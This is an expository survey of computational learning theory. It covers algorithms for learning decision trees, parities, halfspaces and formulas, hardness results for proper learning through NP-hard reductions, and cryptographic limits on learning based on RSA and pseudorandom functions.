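A decision tree tests one variable at a time, and each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the output. Its size is its number of leaves. Trees are harder to learn than lists because a good first test may not determine the output for any example by itself. In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler overcame this difficulty in *Learning decision trees from random examples*, using a measure they called rank.

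A leaf has rank 0. If the two subtrees below a test have different ranks, the whole tree has the larger rank. If they have the same rank, the whole tree's rank is one higher. A chain of single-variable tests, such as the mail list, has rank 1, however long it is, while a full tree with eight leaves has rank 3. The rank rises only where two subtrees of equal rank meet, so a tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves. A tree with s leaves therefore has rank at most log₂ s.

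The search for a tree of rank r that fits a sample is recursive. For each variable, the learner splits the sample by the value of that variable and tries to fit one of the two parts with a tree of rank r − 1. When it succeeds, it makes that variable the root and looks for a tree of rank r for the other part. It never has to undo this choice because, as with lists, a tree that fits the whole sample also fits any part of it. If a tree of rank r fits, at least one of its root's subtrees has rank r − 1 or less, so this step succeeds for some variable.

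With m examples this takes about m(n + 1)^(2r) steps, according to Servedio. Setting r = log₂ s gives a running time of n^O(log s) for trees with s leaves. When s is a power of n, this time is quasi-polynomial, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The method also learns a function in time n^O(log² n) if the function and its negation both have DNF formulas of polynomial size.

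Avrim Blum later gave a shorter proof of the result for trees. In a tree of rank r, starting at the root and always moving to the subtree of lower rank leads to a leaf after at most r tests. Those tests become the first condition of a decision list, and the leaf's label becomes the output for that condition. Removing the leaf and repeating the process produces the rest of the list. Every tree of rank r is therefore an r-decision list, which Rivest's algorithm can learn.

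*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* reports that the n^O(log s) running time was still the best known in November 2026. Most of the faster algorithms found since 1989 assume uniformly distributed examples, according to *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026).

### Linear equations

Parity functions need a different method. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in some set are 1, and the learner does not know the set. If all inputs are equally likely and the set has at least two bits, no single bit is correlated with the label. More generally, any condition that leaves out at least one bit of the set is independent of the label, so a greedy learner that tests short conditions has no basis for choosing among them.

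But each example gives a linear equation. Let a1 be 1 if the first bit belongs to the set and 0 if not, and define a2, a3 and a4 in the same way. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the sample might give:

- 1100 with label 1: a1 + a2 = 1
- 0110 with label 1: a2 + a3 = 1
- 0101 with label 0: a2 + a4 = 0
- 0111 with label 1: a2 + a3 + a4 = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the fourth gives a4 = 0. The third then gives a2 = 0, and the first two give a1 = 1 and a3 = 1. The target is the parity of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination solves such systems in polynomial time for any number of variables. There are 2^n parity functions of n variables, so for 100 variables, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 1,480 examples are enough. The method depends on correct labels, since a single wrong one can leave the system without a solution.

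If the learner uses feature expansion to add a variable for every AND of at most k input bits, it can also learn any parity of those ANDs in time n^O(k). Linear algebra can also learn an AND of any number of parities in polynomial time. The inputs that satisfy several linear equations form an affine subspace, and the learner outputs the smallest such subspace that contains all the positive examples. This is equivalent to running elimination over all the exponentially many parity conditions without listing them.

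### Linear inequalities

The mail rule is also a halfspace, since it outputs 1 exactly when 8x1 + 4x2 − 2x3 is more than 7. The weights come from the decision list, with larger weights for earlier rules so that the first rule that applies outweighs all the later ones. This conversion works for any decision list with single-literal conditions, so all such lists are halfspaces.

To learn a halfspace, the learner treats the weights w1, w2, w3 and the threshold t as unknowns. The example 111 with label 1 gives the inequality w1 + w2 + w3 ≥ t. The example 101 with label 0 gives w1 + w3 < t, which the learner can replace by w1 + w3 ≤ t − 1, because multiplying the weights and the threshold by a large enough number makes the gap at least 1. Finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities is a linear programming problem, which has been solvable in polynomial time since Leonid Khachiyan's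 ellipsoid method of 1979. The VC dimension of halfspaces over n variables is n + 1, so a polynomial number of examples is enough.

According to *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026), it is still unknown whether any algorithm can solve linear programs in a polynomial number of arithmetic steps that does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. This matters when inputs are real numbers with many digits, but it makes no difference to learnability for n-bit inputs, because the coefficients are then all 0 or 1.

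### How learning became a question about polynomials

Halfspaces can represent many more functions when products of variables are added as features. Two-bit parity is not a halfspace, because no weighted sum of x1 and x2 can be above a threshold on 10 and 01 but below it on 00 and 11. With the product x1x2 as an extra variable, x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 > 1/2 computes it. This rule is a polynomial threshold function, meaning that it outputs 1 when a polynomial is positive. To learn one of degree at most d, the learner computes all products of up to d variables for each example and runs linear programming on the expanded examples, which takes time n^O(d).

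The learner does not have to know the polynomial, because the linear program searches for any that fits, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains. So a proof that every function in a class is the sign of some polynomial of degree d immediately gives an algorithm for learning the class. The proof need not mention examples, distributions or running times.

Many earlier results follow this way. A k-DNF formula is true when the sum of its terms is more than 1/2, and each term is a product of at most k factors, so the sum has degree at most k. A k-decision list also has degree at most k, by the weighting used for the mail rule. Blum's observation extends this to trees with s leaves, with degree at most log₂ s. For some other classes, including general DNF formulas, the fastest known algorithms use polynomials.

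In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the parity of n bits requires a polynomial of degree n, so the linear programming method does not learn parities efficiently, although solving linear equations does. Intersections of two halfspaces can also require degree proportional to n, and *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) uses a different technique to learn them in less than exponential time.

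### Formulas and quantum algorithms

Research on quantum computers helped extend the polynomial method to Boolean formulas. A Boolean formula is a tree of AND and OR gates with a literal at each leaf. In 2003, Ryan O'Donnell and Servedio conjectured that every formula with s leaves is the sign of a polynomial of degree about √s. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) describes how quantum algorithms for evaluating formulas led to an answer. If a quantum algorithm looks up input bits q times, the probability that it outputs 1 is a polynomial of degree at most 2q in those bits. If the algorithm is right at least two thirds of the time, that probability minus 1/2 always has the correct sign. Physicists and computer scientists had found algorithms that needed only slightly more than √s look-ups, which nearly proved the conjecture.

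Lee (2009), in *A note on the sign degree of formulas*, removed the excess. His main lemma is about plugging copies of a function into itself. If f requires degree D, then k levels of f require degree at least D^k. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows. Suppose that f has s leaves and that the quantum algorithms give a degree of at most √S × log S for any formula with S leaves. The k-level formula has s^k leaves, so

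D^k ≤ s^(k/2) × k log s.

Taking the k-th root gives D ≤ √s × (k log s)^(1/k). The last factor shrinks to 1 as k grows, so D is at most √s. Lee also showed that this bound is exact for infinitely many sizes, because the parity of √s bits has a formula with s leaves and requires degree √s. The polynomial method therefore learns formulas with s leaves in time n^O(√s). This improves on memorising the label of every input only if s is well below n².

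Quantum ideas also led to one of the newest results. No known algorithm learns circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (Chen, Fatehpuria and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for circuits of size n^γ to 2^(n − cn), where c is proportional to 1/γ. The previous best saving in the exponent was about n/log n.

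Their learner picks a random set of variables and groups the inputs by the values of all the other variables. It learns each group separately with the Perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the weights of a halfspace after each mistake. Within most groups, the circuit simplifies to an OR of CNF formulas with short clauses, apart from a few troublesome variables. The new part is a better polynomial approximation of such CNF formulas, built from a random walk and inspired by quantum search. Anthropic's Fable 5 model proposed the main ideas, and the human authors checked and simplified them.

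### Are the classes too narrow?

None of these classes includes DNF formulas with polynomially many terms of unrestricted length, which Valiant expected any practical learning system to handle. A critic could say that forty years of work have produced ways to learn little beyond short rules.

But these classes are narrow only relative to a fixed list of variables. Rivest pointed out that his proof for decision lists works with any collection of tests, as long as there are polynomially many and each is quick to evaluate. A mail filter could include tests such as "the message mentions an invoice" or "the link leads to a domain registered this week", and a decision list or halfspace over such tests can be a sophisticated rule. Someone still has to choose the tests, much as Valiant's robot had to teach "trunk" and "tusk" before "elephant". Feature expansion creates tests automatically, but only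 from short combinations of existing variables.

There is also evidence that better algorithms would not extend the polynomial-time classes very far. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* proves that, if learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers commonly assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all decision trees with n leaves, or even all functions that depend on only log₂ n of the n variables. Under the stronger of the paper's two assumptions, the same holds for functions that depend on slightly more than log log n variables.

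### Is polynomial time practical?

With 100 variables, polynomials of degree 2 have 5,051 coefficients, which a modern computer can handle easily. Degree 3 polynomials have 166,751, and degree 5 polynomials have about 79 million. A time bound of n^O(k) is polynomial for every fixed k, but the algorithm may be impractical for k as small as 6 or 7.

Distribution-free learning of k-CNF formulas takes many examples, whatever algorithm is used. Among the inputs with exactly k zeros, the OR of any k variables is false on just one, so an AND of such clauses can reject any chosen subset of these inputs. The class therefore shatters the whole set, which contains about 75 million inputs when there are n = 100 variables and k = 5, and a distribution-free learner needs at least a comparable number of examples.

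The difficulty in learning juntas is computational. A 5-junta over 100 variables depends on only five of them, and by the consistent-hypothesis bound about 900 examples are enough to learn it with 95 percent accuracy and 99 percent confidence. The simplest learner tries all 75 million sets of five variables and checks whether any function of those five fits the data. That takes at most 7 × 10^10 checks, or about a minute at a billion checks per second. For 10-juntas, about 15,000 examples are enough, but the learner may need 2.6 × 10^17 checks, which would take eight years at the same speed. No known distribution-free method avoids this kind of growth.

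Decision trees are even worse, because with 100 variables and 100 leaves the rank can be 6, which makes the factor (n + 1)^(2r) about 10^24. The recent lower bound suggests that this growth is mostly unavoidable. For trees with n leaves, it rules out time n^o(log n/(log log n)²), again under the stronger assumption, while the 1989 algorithm takes n^O(log n). The programs people use to build trees are much faster, but they differ greatly from the algorithms with guarantees.

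The objection is therefore fair for large k, but not for conjunctions, parities, halfspaces or lists with single-literal conditions, where the running times have small exponents. The table gives the times for all these classes, without the dependence on ε and δ.

| Class over n variables | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions; ORs of literals | Elimination | polynomial in n |
| k-CNF and k-DNF formulas | Elimination over short clauses or terms | n^O(k) |
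| k-decision lists | Greedy search | n^O(k) |
| k-juntas | Trying every set of k variables | n^O(k) |
| Decision trees with s leaves | Recursive search by rank | n^O(log s) |
| Parity functions; ANDs of parities | Linear equations modulo 2 | polynomial in n |
| Parities of ANDs of at most k variables | Linear equations over the ANDs | n^O(k) |
| Halfspaces | Linear programming | polynomial in n |
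| Polynomial threshold functions of degree d | Linear programming over products | n^O(d) |
| Formulas with s leaves | Polynomials of degree √s | n^O(√s) |
| Depth-3 circuits of size n^γ | Many copies of the Perceptron | 2^(n − Ω(n/γ)) |

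## When the required form of the answer makes learning hard

Elimination can learn a DNF formula with three terms, but its answer is a 3-CNF formula. A user who wants the answer in three-term form needs a proper learner. In 1988, however, Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn DNF formulas with at most k terms, for any fixed k of 2 or more, unless RP = NP.

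RP is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using random choices, with mistakes allowed only when the correct answer is yes. In that case the algorithm must still answer yes with probability at least 1/2, so twenty independent runs all miss a yes less than once in a million times. The theorem involves randomness because a PAC learner works from random examples and may fail.

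### Turning a graph into examples

The proof turns an NP-complete problem, one to which every problem in NP can be reduced, into a learning problem. For three terms, the NP-complete problem can be 3-colouring, which is about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. The problem is to decide whether each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

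A graph with four vertices and the edges 12, 13, 23 and 34 gives a learning problem with one variable for each vertex. Each vertex gives a positive example, with a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere. Each edge gives a negative example, with 0s in the positions of its two endpoints and 1s elsewhere.

One valid colouring puts vertices 1 and 4 in the first colour, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. For each colour, take the AND of the variables whose vertices do not have that colour. This gives the terms x2x3, x1x3x4 and x1x2x4 (leaving out the word AND), and their OR labels all eight examples correctly:

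| Example | Source | x2x3 | x1x3x4 | x1x2x4 | OR of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | vertex 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 | vertex 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1101 | vertex 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1110 | vertex 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0011 | edge 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101 | edge 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1001 | edge 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | edge 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This construction works for any valid colouring. The term for a vertex's own colour omits that vertex's variable, so the vertex's example satisfies it. An edge's example has 0s at two vertices of different colours, and every term contains at least one of those two variables, so the example satisfies no term.

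The converse also holds. Given any three-term formula that fits the sample, colour each vertex by a term that accepts its example. If vertices 1 and 2 received the same term, it would accept both 0111 and 1011. Since x1 and x2 each take both values there, the term could not mention either variable, so it would also accept 0011, which is a negative example. The same argument applies to every edge, so a three-term formula fits the sample exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring. Adding the edges 14 and 24 joins every pair of vertices, so the graph then needs four colours and no three-term formula fits its ten examples.

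The proof based on graph colouring doesn't work for two terms, because 2-colouring a graph is easy. Pitt and Valiant instead used a more general problem, in which items are placed in groups of any size and no group may be all one colour. That problem is NP-complete even with two colours.

### From fitting the sample to learning

A proper learner needs random examples, so the reduction draws them uniformly from the eight in the table and sets ε to 0.1. A hypothesis that gets one of the eight wrong has error at least 1/8, which exceeds ε. A successful learner must therefore output a three-term formula that fits all eight, which gives a colouring.

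If the graph has no 3-colouring, no such formula exists. The learner may then run past its time limit or output something that fails a check against the sample, and in either case the procedure answers no. The procedure never wrongly answers yes, and it wrongly answers no only when the learner fails, so a polynomial-time learner would put 3-colouring in RP and make RP equal to NP. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, ε has to be slightly below 1/(n + m), which keeps the learner's running time polynomial in the size of the graph.

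With that choice of ε, the theorem rules out learners that must reach an error of about 1/(n + m), but not learners that stop at 10 percent. Boosting cannot extend the result to the less accurate learners, because a vote among three-term formulas is generally not a three-term formula. So when the form of the answer is fixed, hardness at modest accuracy needs its own proof.

### The same class with a freer answer

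The 3-CNF learner, run on the same eight examples, strikes out clauses such as x1 OR NOT x2, which is false on 0111, and NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT x3, which is false on 1110. Every surviving clause, except those that are always true, contains at least two variables without negation. The AND of the surviving clauses is true exactly when at most one bit is 0.

This rule labels all eight examples correctly. It also fits the ten examples from the graph that has no 3-colouring, and the examples from every other graph. The learner predicts the labels perfectly without learning anything about colours.

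Pitt and Valiant credited Ravi Boppana with observing that k-term DNF formulas become learnable when the learner may answer with a k-CNF formula. Their hardness theorem therefore applies only when the answer must be a k-term DNF formula, and it doesn't rule out prediction by other rules. Kearns and Valiant later stressed the same point in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, where they looked for hardness results that hold for every form of answer.

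A larger class can therefore be easier to learn properly than a smaller one inside it. Conjunctions are easy to learn properly, but three-term DNF formulas, which include them, are hard. The class of 3-CNF formulas includes all three-term DNF formulas and is easy again. General CNF formulas are hard, which follows from a theorem of Michael Alekhnovich and colleagues on DNF formulas because swapping the labels turns one problem into the other.

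### Longer answers and lower accuracy

In the colouring reduction, a formula with ten terms gives a colouring with ten colours, so letting the learner use more terms than the target has helps only if it is easy to colour a graph with more colours than it needs. Using a 1976 result by Michael Garey and David Johnson on approximate colouring, Pitt and Valiant showed that, unless RP = NP, no efficient learner can learn monotone k-term DNF formulas for k of 4 or more, even if its answers can have up to 2k − 3 terms, which is 17 terms when k is 10.

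They also considered a learner that looks for a single conjunction, instead of the whole rule, that covers a good part of the positive examples and almost none of the negative ones. In the graph above, x2x3 accepts the examples of vertices 1 and 4, which are not joined by an edge. Such a conjunction always corresponds to a set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding large sets like this is NP-hard. So unless RP = NP, for any fixed fraction c, no efficient learner can reliably find such a conjunction that covers a fraction c of the positive examples, even when one exists.

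Servedio surveys the stronger hardness results for learning that followed rapid progress in research on approximation in the 1990s. Alekhnovich and colleagues proved that neither general DNF formulas nor intersections of halfspaces have efficient proper learners. Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket proved that for any constant k, no efficient learner that outputs a k-term DNF formula can learn two-term DNF formulas to accuracy 1/2 + 1/k. With k = 100, for example, an efficient learner cannot guarantee 51 percent accuracy even if it may use fifty times as many terms as the target. All of these results assume only that RP ≠ NP.

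Suprovat Ghoshal and Saket extended the hardness result to learners that may answer with any function of a constant number of halfspaces, again for two-term targets. But a two-term DNF formula can also be written as a 2-CNF formula, so a single halfspace over products of pairs of variables computes it. The obstacle therefore disappears again when the learner is given those products as features.

One result of this type needs no unproved assumption, but it concerns a different model. In that model, the learner proposes a DNF formula, receives an input on which the formula is wrong, and tries again until its proposal is exactly right. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* shows that for targets with log n terms, a learner whose proposals have at most n^(log n) terms needs at least n^((log n)/3) proposals in the worst case. The bound does not carry over to PAC learners because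 they do not have to be exactly right.

### When the learner can ask questions

Valiant's 1984 learner had to output a member of the class, but it could also call ORACLE. The colouring reduction does not work for such a learner. To answer a query about 0110, which has 0s at vertices 1 and 4, the reduction would have to know whether these two vertices have the same colour, so it would already need a colouring.

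Vitaly Feldman got past this obstacle and proved in 2006 that proper learning of DNF formulas is NP-hard even with membership queries. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (2023), Koch, Strassle and Tan describe this as the first NP-hardness result for any PAC learning task with queries, and say it settled a problem Valiant raised in 1984 and 1985. Feldman's result applies only to learners whose error must shrink as the inputs get longer.

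Koch and colleagues then did the same for decision trees. They used a function whose input marks some of a graph's vertices and whose value is 1 if the marked vertices are exactly the two ends of an edge. For the four-vertex graph, the value is 1 on 1100 and 0 on 1001. The reduction can answer any query about this function by checking the list of edges, without solving a hard problem.

The difficulty is keeping the tree small. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge, such as vertices 1 and 3 in the example. A tree can test the members of a cover first and output 0 if none of them is marked, so a cover of size k gives a tree of size at most k + m + mn. If every cover has at least k' vertices, every tree has size at least k' + m. The mn in the first bound can exceed the difference between k and k', so the proof adds ℓ more blocks of n bits to the input. This multiplies k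 + m and k' + m by ℓ + 1 but leaves mn unchanged. With a large ℓ, the size of the smallest tree shows whether the graph has a small cover, which is NP-hard to determine even approximately.

The last step is to show that a tree that is only approximately correct reveals the same information. Koch and colleagues identified a small set of inputs such that any tree correct on just those inputs must be large, then strengthened the argument to rule out learners with a fixed error rate. Ruling out polynomial-time learners requires only the assumption that RP ≠ NP, although Servedio describes the theorem as depending on the exponential-time hardness of satisfiability. A stronger assumption is needed only to rule out slower learners. For example, a learner that runs in time 2^(n^0.4) would solve satisfiability in time about 2^(n^0.8).

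For decision trees, the assumption used to prove that learning is hard depends on how much freedom the learner has in the form of its answer. The table draws on Servedio's survey and *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024), which proved the result in the last row. The target is a tree of size s, and ETH stands for the exponential time hypothesis.

| Learner uses | Permitted answer | Excluded running time | Assumption |
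|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | A tree of size s | Polynomial | RP ≠ NP |
| Random examples | A tree larger by any constant factor | Polynomial | RP ≠ NP |
| Random examples | A tree larger by a polynomial factor | Polynomial | ETH |
| Random examples | Any DNF formula | About n^(log log s) | Randomised ETH |
| Examples and queries | A tree of size s | Polynomial | RP ≠ NP |
| Examples and queries | A tree larger by any constant factor | Polynomial | RP ≠ NP |

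The bound in the fourth row comes from *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022). Because ETH and its randomised version are false, the proofs behind the third and fourth rows no longer establish anything as they stand. The other four rows are unaffected.

### Monotone circuits

*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, July 2026) proves a hardness result that allows the learner far more freedom in its answer. The target is a monotone formula of size n over n variables. The learner may answer with a monotone circuit, built from AND and OR gates, of size up to n^((log n)^(1−α)) for any fixed α > 0, which is larger than any polynomial. Assuming randomised ETH, learning still takes time n^Ω(log n). Previously, nobody had proved hardness under a standard worst-case assumption even for learners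 limited to circuits of size n^(1+α). The theorem does not cover answers with NOT gates.

The proof starts from a satisfiability problem F with v variables and builds a source of labelled examples. If F has a solution, a monotone formula of size n labels every example correctly. If it has none, every monotone circuit of size below n^Ω(log n) labels little more than half of the examples correctly. A learner with 90 percent accuracy could tell these cases apart. To create this difference in circuit size, Cavalar and colleagues wrote a second formula, which encodes the statement that F has a certain kind of short proof of unsolvability. This statement is easy to refute when F has a solution and hard to refute otherwise. A "lifting theorem" then converts the difficulty of refuting a formula into the size of the monotone circuits for a related function.

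The refutation of ETH three months later removed this theorem's premise, but a slightly weaker version holds under an assumption that has not been refuted. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend the hypothesis that satisfiability with v variables takes more than 2^(v^(1−ε)) steps for every fixed ε > 0, and also state a version for randomised algorithms. The reduction takes only about 2^√v steps and produces examples of about that length, so v is roughly (log n)². Under the randomised version of the hypothesis, learning therefore takes more than n^((log n)^(1−ε)) steps for every fixed ε > 0, which is still more than polynomial.

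### Is a proper answer worth demanding?

For prediction alone, there is little reason to require the rule to take a particular form. A mail filter that catches the right messages is equally useful whether its rule is a 3-CNF formula or a three-term DNF formula.

Requiring a proper answer can reduce the amount of data needed, though. There are at most 3^300 three-term DNF formulas over 100 variables, so by the consistent-hypothesis bound, about 6,700 examples are enough for 95 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence. A 3-CNF learner chooses among all subsets of about 1.3 million clauses, which raises the bound to about 18 million examples. Fewer examples may be enough in either case, and the second figure may be far too high when the target has only three terms. Still, a larger set of possible answers can be a real disadvantage where labelled examples are expensive.

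More often, the form is required because people want to read the rule. Koch and colleagues point out that decision trees have long been the standard example of an interpretable model, and that someone may want to convert an accurate but opaque model into a tree by querying it. Pitt and Valiant noted that formulas much longer than necessary may be a disadvantage when people have to understand them. A tree, too, is readable only if it is small. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm always outputs a tree, but for a target of size s that tree can have n^Ω(log s) leaves. Koch and colleagues report no progress since then on this problem for random examples.

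The hardness proofs also depend on unusual distributions, made from graphs chosen to be difficult. Under the uniform distribution, a learner with queries can find decision trees of size s in almost polynomial time. So the theorems rule out only a guarantee for all data, and some methods may still find short, readable rules on the data people actually have.

More data or better questions would not restore that guarantee. The theorem of Koch and colleagues holds even if the learner starts with a complete description of the distribution and of the target function, written out as a decision tree. Finding a shorter way to write down what the learner already knows is still hard.

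## Hardness from cryptography, whatever the form of the answer

Pitt and Valiant's theorem does not rule out learners that predict with rules of another form. Showing that prediction itself is infeasible requires a function that no quickly evaluated rule can approximate, and cryptographers try to build such functions.

Valiant pointed out in 1984 that if secure ciphers exist and are quick to use, some functions with small circuits are not learnable. Such a cipher encodes messages with a function E_k, where k is a secret key. It is secure in this sense if an attacker who can obtain the encodings of many messages of their choice (a chosen-plaintext attack) still cannot find a program that computes E_k, even approximately. No efficient learner can then learn E_k, even with membership queries.

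The remark depends on a strong notion of security. A cipher normally only has to hide messages, which it can do even if its encoding function is easy to learn. In public-key cryptography, for example, the encoding program is public. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined and built functions with the property Valiant needed.

### Functions that look random

A pseudorandom function family contains one function f_s for each n-bit key s. Each function takes an n-bit input and returns one bit. The family must have two properties:

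- every f_s has a circuit of polynomial size;
- no polynomial-time algorithm that can ask for the values of an unknown function at inputs of its choice can tell whether the function is f_s for a random s, or a truly random function with a separate coin flip for each of the 2^n inputs.

For n = 100 the family contains 2^100 functions, as many as there are parity functions over 100 variables. The same 1,480 or so examples are therefore enough for a learner with unlimited time. But while Gaussian elimination finds parities quickly, no similarly fast method can learn this family.

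To see why, suppose that an efficient algorithm A learns all small circuits. A could then test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom:

1. Run A with ε = 0.1. When it needs an example, choose a random input and ask for the function's value there. When it makes a membership query, pass the query on.
2. Compare A's hypothesis with the function on 1,000 new random inputs.
3. If they agree on more than 600, answer "pseudorandom". Otherwise, answer "random".

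If the function is f_s, A's guarantee applies, and the hypothesis should agree with the function on about 900 or more of the test inputs. If the function is truly random, its values on inputs A has not seen are coin flips that A cannot predict, and A has seen only a tiny fraction of the 2^n inputs. The hypothesis then agrees with the function on about 500 test inputs, and the chance that it agrees on more than 600 is below one in a billion. The test would therefore distinguish the two cases, which contradicts the second property, so A cannot exist.

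This proof rules out learners that can make queries, that only have to handle uniformly distributed inputs, or that may answer in any form that is quick to evaluate. It also rules out a learner with 51 percent accuracy, because about 100,000 new inputs are enough to distinguish 51 percent from 50. Boosting could not rule out such a learner for uniform inputs.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built their functions from a pseudorandom generator. This is a fast program G that stretches a random n-bit string into 2n bits that no fast test can distinguish from 2n random bits. G0 and G1 denote the two halves of its output. Evaluating f_s on the input 101 means applying G1 to s, then G0 to the result, then G1 again, and keeping one bit. Johan Håstad and colleagues later showed how to build a generator from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs.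 So if any one-way function exists, no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits.

This is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, but the result shows only that general circuits are hard to learn. Evaluating f_s takes n applications of G in a row, so the circuits are deep, and the result does not cover simpler classes such as formulas.

### Learning to decrypt

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* uses public-key cryptography to extend hardness results to simpler classes. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages and keeps a private key that makes decryption easy. Eve, an eavesdropper, can use the program to encrypt as many random messages as she likes. Each ciphertext, paired with its message, is a labelled example of the decryption function. If Eve could learn that function from examples, she could read the messages that other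 people send to Alice.

Kearns and Valiant stressed that this is a fair learning problem. The private key gives a small circuit for decryption, so a moderate amount of data determines the function. If Alice and Bob had instead scrambled their messages with a long table of random bits, Eve would learn nothing from examples, but only because there would be no short rule to find.

A small version of the RSA cipher shows how this works. Alice chooses the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, N = 55. To encrypt a message x, anyone can compute x³ and take the remainder after division by 55, so 2 becomes 8. Alice decrypts by raising the ciphertext to the power d, where

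d = (2(5 − 1)(11 − 1) + 1)/3 = 27,

and 8^27 leaves the remainder 2. Eve needs the two primes to compute d by this formula. They are easy to find for 55, but nobody has published a feasible way to factor the product of two random 1,024-bit primes on an ordinary computer.

Learning concerns functions with a single output bit, so Kearns and Valiant asked only for the last binary digit of the message, which says whether it is odd. Eve can produce examples like these:

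| Message | Ciphertext | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 13 | 1 |

Werner Alexi and colleagues had proved that anyone who can guess this digit slightly better than chance can recover the whole message. So even a weak learner would break RSA.

### Moving the work into the input

Alice doesn't need to multiply 27 copies of 8 together. She can square repeatedly, taking remainders after division by 55, to get the powers 8^1, 8^2, 8^4, 8^8 and 8^16:

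8, 9, 26, 16, 36.

Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, she multiplies 8, 9, 16 and 36. Their product, 41,472, leaves the remainder 2. But each square depends on the one before, so a 2,048-bit N requires about 2,000 squarings in a row. No known formula of polynomial size can compute the result.

Kearns and Valiant avoided this problem by writing the whole list of squares into the input, so that the example "8, label 0" becomes "8, 9, 26, 16, 36, label 0". Eve can compute the list herself from 8 and 55, so the function is as hard to learn as before. Decryption is now much simpler, because it only requires multiplying the numbers that the private key selects. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover had shown that a circuit whose depth grows only like log n can do this, and any such circuit can be rewritten as a formula of polynomial size. So if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn Boolean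 formulas, whatever form its answer takes.

Servedio compares this trick with feature expansion. In both cases the added quantities make the target simpler, but here the learner gains nothing. Dana Angluin described the computations whose results are added to the input as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant". Adding them makes the input longer. With primes of l bits, Kearns and Valiant's examples have up to 4l² + 8l + 2 bits, which is about 4.2 million for 1,024-bit primes.

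### The classes this method covers

The same method works with two other problems. One is to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave the remainder 3 after division by 4. The other is to recognise quadratic residues, the numbers that are perfect squares in arithmetic modulo N. An efficient learner for any of these classes would solve all three problems, even if it were only slightly more accurate than chance:

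- Boolean formulas of polynomial size, including monotone formulas in which each variable occurs only once;
- deterministic finite automata, which read the input one bit at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in;
- constant-depth threshold circuits, a simple kind of neural network in which each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.

Valiant's 1984 algorithm could learn formulas in which each variable occurs only once, but it used elaborate oracles. The new result shows that random examples alone are not enough to learn these formulas efficiently. For automata, Kearns and Valiant relied on a proof by Pitt and Manfred Warmuth that an efficient learner for automata would also yield an efficient learner for formulas.

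The proof for quadratic residues has an extra difficulty. Eve can make positive examples by squaring random numbers, but to make negative examples she has to multiply random squares by a non-square u. Half of the suitable candidates for u are non-squares, and she cannot tell which. So she picks one, trains the learner, and checks whether its hypothesis classifies well over half of a set of known squares as squares, but only about half of all candidates. If it fails, she tries another u.

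Kearns and Valiant also proved, in general, that no efficient algorithm can learn a class whose members can decrypt some secure public-key cipher once the private key is built in.

Their results also limit how well any efficient algorithm can compress labelled data. Suppose a small formula labels a sample of S bits, and the shortest such formula has length L. Under the same assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a fitting rule, in any form, of length at most L² × S^0.99. When the sample is large, a rule that short would also predict new labels well, so the algorithm would be an efficient learner, which the assumptions rule out.

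The method does not apply to learners that make membership queries, because such a learner may ask about a ciphertext that Eve did not produce and cannot decrypt. An algorithm of Angluin's learns automata efficiently with queries. But Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved that formulas remain hard to learn even with queries if some ciphers are secure against attackers who can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted.

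### Ciphers with simpler decryption

The general theorem gives researchers a reason to look for ciphers that are easier to decrypt. In *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov (2006) used two of Oded Regev's lattice-based ciphers. A lattice is a grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basic vectors. Anyone who could break the first cipher could quickly find the shortest vector in every lattice where that vector is much shorter than all vectors in other directions. The cipher is therefore secure as long as this problem is hard in the worst case, whereas the security of number-theoretic ciphers depends on factoring being hard on average.

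To decrypt a whole number W in this cipher, Alice multiplies it by a secret number A and checks whether the result is within 1/4 of a whole number. If A = 0.3, for example, W = 7 gives 2.1, which is close enough, and W = 5 gives 1.5, which is not.

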